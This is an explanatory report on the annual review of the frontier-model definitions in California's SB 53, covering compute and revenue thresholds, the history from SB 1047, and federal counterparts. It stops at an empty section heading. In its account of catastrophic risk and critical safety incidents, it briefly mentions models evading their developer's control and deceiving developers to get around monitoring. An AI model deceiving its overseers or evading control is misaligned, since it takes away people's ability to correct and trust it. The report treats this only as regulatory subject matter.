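# California's annual review of the frontier AI definitions in SB 53

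## What SB 53 regulates and how its three definitions work

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Three definitions determine whom it covers: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. They rely on one threshold for computation and one for revenue, both of which can go out of date, so the law requires the California Department of Technology, the state's information technology agency, to review the definitions annually. The Department must assess recent evidence, recommend whether and how to update each definition, and report to the Legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, shows no end date for the duty.

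Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes California as the first state to impose broad safety and transparency requirements on developers of advanced models. The law mostly requires disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, pointed out that developers must explain how they handle danger but that the law sets no standard for how well they must handle it.

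SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The incident counts only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover bias, copyright or job losses.

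### The definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds three definitions on that of a "foundation model", an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chess program is not a foundation model, however much computation went into it. The Department's annual review covers the three definitions but not the definition of a foundation model.

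A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 (1 followed by 26 zeros) "integer or floating-point operations". The definition does not depend on what the model can do, how it scores on tests or how many people use it.

A **frontier developer** is a person (in practice, a company) who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the same threshold. Because intended computing power counts once training has begun, a company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer on the first day of the run, when it has performed almost none of them.

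A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large. The revenue need not come from AI or from California. Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, a frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

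### What each definition triggers

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer below the revenue threshold need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Many companies already publish this information in the "system card" or "model card" that accompanies a release, and the law accepts such a document as compliance.

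Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or bodily injury after someone steals or tampers with the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or after the developer loses control of the model. They also include cases, even without injury, where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic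 risk, and from silencing or punishing employees in safety roles who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

Large frontier developers have additional duties. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

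Under one of these duties, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of frontier models. The summaries are confidential and due every three months by default, though the company may set another reasonable schedule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the summaries were needed because transparency reports cover only released models, and the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

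The revenue threshold also affects enforcement. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under SB 53. Its employees could still sue if they suffered retaliation.

### Counting operations

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. It is usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers usually store the numbers. A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations over the whole of training, regardless of speed. The total and the speed are easy to confuse, and the same committee analysis does so when it describes an earlier California bill and defines FLOP as operations "per second". *Training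 Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with a single Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in total. Reaching California's threshold in a week would take more than half a million such chips.

Developers seldom need to count operations one by one, because a short formula comes close enough:

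$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*C* is the training computation, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model trains on). *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces the approximation to a study OpenAI published in 2020.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction in a "forward pass", which takes about two operations per parameter, roughly a multiplication and an addition. A "backward pass" then works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these *N* is the number of *active* parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to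 Post-Training* (2026).

Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

The model is above the threshold, so SB 53 treats it as a frontier model. Trained on 30 trillion tokens, the same design would use 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a much smaller model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which the Commission puts at 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The formula gives the same figure. California's threshold is more than 1,300 times higher.

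### Computation after the first training run

Under SB 53, the total must include the computing used for the first long training run, usually called pre-training, and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely.

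So a model can become a frontier model after pre-training has ended. Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model adds a round of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 3 trillion tokens of practice answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimates the compute for such a stage by adding a forward pass to write the answers, a forward pass by a reference copy of the model to check how far the new version has drifted, and a full training step at the usual 6 operations per active parameter per token. The sum is about 10 operations per active parameter per token, or 1.5 × 10^25 operations for this developer. That brings the model's total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold.

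If the developer counted only the training step, however, this would add 0.9 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, which is still below the 10^26 threshold. Computing "for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the answers, since reinforcement learning can't happen without them, but SB 53 has no accounting rule that settles this. It also has no rule for computation used to make artificial training data with another model.

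It is also unclear how the definitions apply to a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's finished model. Read literally, the definition of a frontier model includes the computing power used in the original training run, so the modified model is a frontier model. But the company is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition counts the computing power that the company itself "has used, or intends to use".

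Heim and Koessler would exclude training after pre-training from the count. They argue that the statistical link between computation and performance holds for pre-training, and that measuring again after every adjustment would be a heavy burden. They also argue that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Yet they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. Their argument that later training adds little computation was reasonable in 2024, but it holds only while reinforcement learning remains a small share of the total. SB 53's wording applies whatever that share is.

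### Why a law would use such numbers

A company has to estimate the computation for a training run in order to budget for it, so it can know before training that a law based on computation will apply. Legislators worried about weapons and cyberattacks would presumably prefer to regulate models that can help with them, but nobody can test a model for those abilities before it exists. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. On their 2024 figures, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25, so a high threshold leaves out university groups and most start-ups.

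Training computation is less closely linked to danger. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each step has exceptions, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call computation "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, comes to much the same conclusion and advises against using training computation alone.

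SB 53 uses revenue as a proxy for a company's capacity to bear the cost of compliance. The Legislature declared in the bill that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against customary measures of company size because they can sweep in huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, and can miss small firms with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. SB 53 avoids the first problem by applying the revenue test only to companies that have already met the computation test, but it leaves the second. A laboratory with billions from investors and little revenue would have the lighter duties, whatever its model could do. The Legislature acknowledged a similar limitation in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier,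 may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Neither threshold adjusts automatically, although what each one represents changes over time. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the computation threshold. If a new method halved the requirement, the 1.2 × 10^26 model above could have an equally capable successor at 6 × 10^25, which SB 53 would not cover. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so ever smaller companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. SB 53 does not adjust the $500 million figure for inflation, so that threshold also covers slightly smaller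 companies each year.

Because these pressures oppose one another, no formula written in 2025 could have determined in which direction later legislators should change the definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computation needed for pre-training as a good example of a proxy that can go wrong, and argues that any legal threshold for frontier AI needs "the capacity to be changed over time". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had gone further, urging policymakers to provide a way to replace the measure itself as well as the value. The annual review is broad enough to allow this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Department may recommend definitions based on what models can do instead of on computation or revenue.

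## From binding regulations to recommendations, 2024 to 2025

Under SB 53, the Department recommends new definitions, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, would have let a state body change the thresholds itself by regulation. SB 1047 was a stricter bill that the Legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed a month later. Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills.

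### SB 1047 and the "covered model"

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on the developer of any "covered model", the counterpart of SB 53's "frontier model". Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

When Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, it assigned oversight of these models to a new Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology, as DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024) reported. Developers would have certified their compliance every year, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists reviewing those certifications among the Division's duties. The bill still placed the Division within the Department when the Senate passed it on 21 May 2024, according to Digital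 Policy Alert's *Creation of Frontier Model Division under Department of Technology*.

Until then, the Division would have supervised developers without any say in which models the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the power to update the definition, and its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, explains why. The bill set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, roughly ten times what the most advanced models of the day had used, and the committee thought this could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might make a 10^25 model capable of critical harm, or 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, in which case it would make little sense to test them rigorously once models a thousand times larger existed.

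The committee was more worried about a second threshold, for fine-tuning. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill treated the result as a new covered model and made that person responsible for it. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for what others had done to its model. The committee doubted that any developer could make guarantees covering so much modification by others. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

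The committee's amendments therefore required the Division to update both thresholds by regulation. They also moved the Division from the Department to the Department's parent body, the Government Operations Agency, and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. The committee reasoned that a body with power over who is subject to the law needed more public accountability and a wider range of views in its leadership. Because the same amendments made both changes, the Department was never in line to hold the power to update the definition.

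The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which is SB 1047 as amended on 3 July 2024, has the full wording. Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A sufficiently fine-tuned copy of such a model also counted. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Division had to "issue regulations to update the definition". It had to weigh three things:

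- how much computation had gone into models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm
- similar thresholds in federal law and guidance
- the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community

If the Division missed the date, the old numbers stayed in force until it acted.

The Division could not change the $100 million figure, so it could have exempted models from the law much more easily than it could have added them. A newly trained model had to pass both the cost and computation tests. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that rate, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied to it. Cutting the computation threshold to 10^25, where a run cost about $7 million, would have covered nothing new, but raising it well above 10^26 would have exempted models. Cheaper chips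 would have increased this imbalance each year. The committee recognized part of the problem, noting that the Legislature might have to change the cost figure itself if a dangerous 10^26 model came to cost less than $100 million.

By the time SB 1047 passed, in votes on 28 and 29 August, the Division had been removed from the bill. The final text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), made the Government Operations Agency responsible for the yearly regulations and required the Board's approval before they took effect. The Agency still could not change the $100 million training-cost threshold. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the Board would by this stage have nine members.

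### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a year to the day before he signed SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later reprinted much of his veto message. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, such as whether they deploy it in a high-risk setting or feed it sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

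By these criticisms, the bill covered too few models if small ones can be dangerous, and too many if large ones mostly do harmless things. Both follow from the view that size is a poor indicator of danger, and the Agency could not have resolved that objection through its yearly regulations. It could change the number of operations, but the statute required the updated definition to include a computation threshold, and the Agency could not remove the cost test.

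Newsom also wrote that "adaptability is critical" and that any framework must keep pace with the technology, although the bill he vetoed required an update every year. His statement is consistent with the veto if he wanted a law that could adapt in more ways than changing its numerical thresholds. He asked for a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and commissioned a group of experts to advise on one.

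### The Working Group on thresholds

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, quotes the report's main passages on thresholds.

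The Working Group compared thresholds by how early a developer can find out that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. No single measure does best on all of these and also tracks risk. The Working Group distrusted company size as a measure. Among measures of what goes into a model, it thought training computation "may still be the most attractive option", because data set size and spending are hard to compare between companies. But it would use computation, if at all, as an easy first filter, and it wanted legislators to watch how developers' use of computation was changing.

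The Working Group cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of using other measures. The Act starts from a computation threshold but also lets the regulator consider test results, energy consumption and the number of users. The group did not recommend any one measure, but it wanted the law to allow for replacing the measures as well as updating their values, whereas SB 1047's regulations could only have updated the values.

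### The Attorney General's power

The July 2025 text of SB 53 placed its duties on a "large developer", which before 2027 meant anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation. As in SB 1047, the old definition would have remained in force until a regulation replaced it.

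A proposed section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code provided that by 1 January 2027, "and annually thereafter", the Attorney General "may adopt regulations to update the definition". The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The Attorney General had to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested parties, as under SB 1047. The section added early determination, simplicity and verifiability by outsiders as considerations, which closely follow the Working Group's criteria.

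Because the bill used the word "may", an Attorney General who never issued a regulation would have broken no rule, whereas SB 1047 made the regulations compulsory. The privacy committee's July analysis was inconsistent on this point. One passage says that the Attorney General "is required to update" the definition from 2027, while others describe updating as optional.

In another respect the power was wider than SB 1047's. The new definition did not have to contain a computation threshold, and the committee expected that the Attorney General could use model capabilities or a developer's financial resources instead. But the definition could cover only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the Legislature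 with a proposal and could not add those developers to the definition without a new statute. The July text therefore already relied on a report and a recommendation to address the small but dangerous models that Newsom had raised.

At the July hearing the committee also added a revenue test of $100 million. It cited the Working Group's doubts about using computation alone, although the group's report had also advised against ordinary measures of company size, such as revenue. The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published that month. The figure was part of the definition of a large developer, so the Attorney General could have revised it, whereas no agency could have revised the $100 million figure in SB 1047.

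New York's legislature had by then passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act. The committee noted that the New York bill gave no official a comparable power to change its scope.

### The objections

The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups made the fullest objection on record in a letter of 12 July 2025, which the privacy committee reprinted at length. The groups opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. They welcomed the attempt to make the law adaptable but made two complaints about the method, which are hard to reconcile with each other.

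The groups' first objection was that the power was too narrow. The Attorney General could adjust the definition only within the category of large, well-resourced developers, and so could not extend it to a small company even if evidence showed that the company's model was dangerous. The groups wanted a law that responds to "all relevant scientific evidence, not some of it", and preferred a scope based on what models can do.

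They also thought this was too much power for the Attorney General. They warned against letting bodies outside the Legislature, "particularly ones without subject matter expertise", change the law's scope with too little public or legislative scrutiny. They wrote that the Attorney General should by no means have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to the law. "Unfettered" overstates the power, since the text listed what the regulations had to reflect and excluded one class of developers.

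The groups' most practical observation was that the text said the Attorney General "may" act annually, which did not oblige the office to look at the evidence every year. It could just as easily act every five years. They wrote that an annual review by a legislative oversight committee would "arguably" give more assurance that the definition kept up. They did not propose this, and said only that SB 53 had not yet found the right approach. They also raised the idea of writing the text to anticipate future national or international tests of model capability.

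Chamber of Progress, another industry association, opposed the bill outright and focused on the threshold. It criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in SB 1047 but not SB 53, and asked for a threshold based on capabilities, deployment and use.

The bill's supporters argued that the Attorney General's power put the Working Group's advice into law. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and a group of allied organisations wrote that the Attorney General would consider the same factors as the report. They presented the restriction to well-resourced developers as a safeguard, while the Chamber of Commerce and its allies considered it a defect.

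### The amendments of 5 September 2025

Further amendments to Wiener's bill on 5 September replaced the Attorney General's power with an annual report by the Department, which the privacy committee said gives the Department "advisory authority". They also split "large developer" into the current categories of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

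The change removed the power to revise the definitions by regulation but strengthened the duty to review them. The Attorney General could have ignored the definitions indefinitely, whereas the Department must review them every year. The definitions now change only if the Legislature passes a bill.

| Text | Who would act | Compulsory? | What could change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Frontier Model Division | Yes, yearly | The computation thresholds | Binding |
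| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | Yes, yearly | The computation thresholds | Binding |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | No | The whole definition of "large developer", within limits | Binding |
| SB 53, from 5 September 2025 | Department of Technology | Yes, yearly | Any of the three definitions | Advice to the Legislature |

The Department's remit is also wider than the Attorney General's would have been. The July text would have let the Attorney General issue regulations on only one definition, and those regulations could not have covered smaller developers. The Department can make recommendations on all three definitions, and it needs no special procedure to recommend covering smaller companies, since all its recommendations go to the Legislature.

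The rise to $500 million is harder to classify. The committee lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill, and it did reduce the duties of developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. But the July version, after the committee added its revenue test, placed no duties on developers below $100 million, however much computation they used. The September version gives every frontier developer the basic duties on transparency and incident reporting. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the July version but is covered now.

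The record only partly explains these changes. In its analysis for the hearing of 11 September, the committee wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns" and listed 13 examples, including the removal of the Attorney General's power, the loss of mandatory audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gave this reason for the list as a whole and did not say who asked for which change. Wiener's statement in the analysis describes the bill's main features but does not mention the annual review.

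It is reasonable to infer that the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had some influence here. They had objected to this power eight weeks earlier, and the replacement resembles the annual review they had mentioned, with a state department in place of a legislative committee. But the September text also moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, so the loss of the power over definitions may instead have been part of a wider decision to leave the Attorney General mainly with enforcement. A general reluctance to let agencies make rules is a less likely cause, because the same text allows the Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations recognising federal rules that meet set conditions.

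The new $500 million revenue figure is difficult to trace to the trade groups' published arguments, which opposed using company size at all. In September the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for the improvements but repeated their objection to company size, citing the new figure as an example. They wrote that SB 53 applied to models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had that much revenue, which overlooks the bill's duties on smaller frontier developers. They still opposed the bill unless he amended it, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the new text.

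The committee gives no reason for assigning the review of the definitions to the Department, whose existing job it describes as approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects. The first drafts of SB 1047 also chose the Department, but they would have created a new division within it for the purpose. SB 53 gave the Department the annual review without creating such a division.

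## What the Department must consider

Subdivision (a) of section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code sets the Department an aim for each of the three definitions, and subdivision (b) lists five factors to take into account. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the text in force since January 2026.

Under subdivision (a), the evidence the Department assesses must be relevant to "the purposes of this chapter", meaning the chapter of the code that SB 53 created. The Department's recommendations must aim to make the definitions accurately reflect the technology, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It may recommend no change, but only after assessing the evidence.

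The chapter opens with its short title and definitions rather than a statement of purposes. The closest substitute is the list of findings at the start of the bill, reprinted with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public collection of AI laws. Besides wanting to follow the frontier and spare smaller companies, the Legislature wrote there that it wanted to warn policymakers and the public about serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems.

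### The aim for each definition

The definition of a frontier model should apply to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The present definition covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even one that was three years behind the leading models when it was released.

The definition of a frontier developer should apply to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier", so making a frontier model should not be enough to qualify. Under the present definition, it nearly is enough. A company that trained one such model in 2025 and then left the field would remain a frontier developer indefinitely, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one.

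The definition of a large frontier developer should apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers. Revenue is only one kind of resource, so this wording gives the Department good grounds to consider capital or spending too.

### Two readings of "frontier"

Whether the Department should favour a higher or lower computation threshold depends partly on what "frontier" means. It could mean the leading models of the day, whatever they can do, or every model able to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is no longer among the leading models.

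Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model in 2026 with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. By 2029 the leading laboratories are training models with 10^28 operations. On the moving-group reading, the Department might recommend a threshold of 10^27. If the Legislature agreed, the 2026 model would stop being a frontier model, although its capabilities had not changed.

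Most of SB 53's protections would lapse for a model that no longer counted as a frontier model, because the law defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models. If thieves stole the model's weights and people died as a result, the developer would have no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services, though SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving other foundation models. The developer's safety framework would no longer have to cover the model either.

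Under the danger reading, the threshold would stay low enough to keep covering the 2026 model, so it would also cover new models of the same size. By Heim and Koessler's figures for rental costs and falling chip prices, the cost of a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fall from about $105 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2029. Companies far behind the leaders could afford that and would then have SB 53's basic duties, although most would still fall below the revenue threshold for the heavier ones.

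The Legislature's findings support the moving-group reading, since they mention the possibility of dangerous models "behind the frontier". If "frontier" simply meant "dangerous", no dangerous model could be behind it. The law firm Orrick reads the review the same way in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It describes the review as a guard against "scope creep", which would occur as more developers crossed a fixed threshold, and expects updates to keep only the most advanced models in scope.

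One argument for the danger reading is the law's purpose. SB 53's safety duties concern catastrophic risk, so it would be odd to stop applying them to a model that could still help someone build a weapon. Another is the wording of the aims, which use "applies to" without "only", so a definition that covers some older models as well as the leading ones would still fit.

For comparison, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026 explicitly ties coverage to danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have a Commerce Department official set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. California's aims contain no such test.

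The moving-group reading therefore fits the text better, though the missing "only" lets the Department recommend a threshold that rises more slowly than the frontier. The danger reading is also limited because SB 53 places its duties on developers. If the laboratory behind the 2026 model is still a leader in 2029, a low threshold keeps the model within its safety framework. But if the laboratory is no longer "at the frontier", a definition of frontier developer limited to the leaders would free it from SB 53, however dangerous its old model was.

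### Federal definitions and the duty to align

The first factor in subdivision (b) is similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations. In general, the Department only has to take these into account. But if a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the Department "shall align" with it to the extent that the definition is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

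The duty to align is the only part of subdivision (b) that requires a particular result, and it applies only to the Department's recommendations. The Department must consider everything else on the list but can decide against it.

As of early December 2026, the Department appears to have no federal definition to align with. The nearest precedent is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. It initially set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used. President Trump revoked the order, including its reporting threshold, on 20 January 2025.

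In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that used the same number, controlling exports of the weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the rule as an example of a compute threshold. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

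The Trump administration has since created its own category, "covered frontier models". Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bases the decision on a classified process for testing a model's cyber capabilities. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

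Even if this designation counts as federal guidance that the Department must consider, it would be hard to use. The process covers cyberattacks but not other risks such as biological weapons, and its threshold is classified, so developers can't compare their models with it. The agencies finished the accompanying framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it.

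Congress has considered several definitions without adopting one. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to Congress's approval. Obernolte and Trahan published a broader draft in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". Their July bill has no revenue threshold for that category. A recommendation based on the June draft would have been out of date within two months, which is a practical reason to limit the Department's duty to definitions that have become law.

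The July bill is changing too. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). There was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

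A narrower federal rule could still contain a relevant definition. Lau and colleagues mention an interim Commerce Department rule of 16 November on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. But a definition written for export controls would bind California's Department only to the extent that it suited a law about catastrophic risk.

If the FRONTIER Act passed with its July definitions, the duty to align would require little change to California's definition of a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and the bill's wording is close to California's. The definitions of a large frontier developer differ more, because the bill requires gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months and including affiliates.

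A laboratory that spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million in total would be large under the bill but not in California. A frontier developer with $2 billion in annual revenue that spent $600 million on AI over three years would be large only in California. To align fully with the bill, the Department would have to recommend releasing the second developer from the heavier duties. It could decline if it thought this inconsistent with covering "well-resourced" developers.

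The bill would also let the Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them, so aligning California's thresholds with the federal ones could only raise them over time. Such a law might make California's definitions matter much less, because the July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in some of the areas SB 53 regulates. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under Trahan's revised summary of 19 November, state laws more protective than the bill would survive.

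The first factor does not include other states' laws, although New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI safety. The Department may still consider them as recent developments, or if officials from those states send comments. But it has no duty to match them, even if New York changes its threshold. It is less clear whether the first factor covers the European Union's AI Act. The Act is binding law in 27 countries and not an international standard in the usual sense, but the Department could reasonably treat its threshold as evidence of what other governments accept.

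### The remaining four factors

The second factor is input from stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The word "including" means the list is not exhaustive, and the California Department of Technology accepted comments from any interested individual. Subdivision (b) does not give any group's views extra weight or require the Department to answer objections. The definitions particularly matter to the open-source community because a small group that builds on someone else's published model weights needs to know whether doing so could make it a frontier developer.

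The third factor is how well a company can tell, before it begins to train or deploy a model, whether it will be a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. It is better for the company to be able to tell earlier, "if possible". The fourth is how complex it is to work out whether a company or model is covered. Simpler is better, again "if possible".

The fifth consideration is whether outsiders can verify the definitions. Subdivision (b) favours definitions that "parties other than the frontier developer" can check, but it does not specify who those parties are. A definition that an auditor could check from confidential records would meet this wording even if the public could not check it.

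The five factors mostly concern whether a definition is practical, and a count of operations has a practical advantage over a test of what a finished model can do. None of the factors directly addresses how well a definition identifies dangerous models. Danger becomes relevant through subdivision (a), which refers to the law's purposes and the scientific literature.

### A model that ends at 1.1 × 10^26 operations

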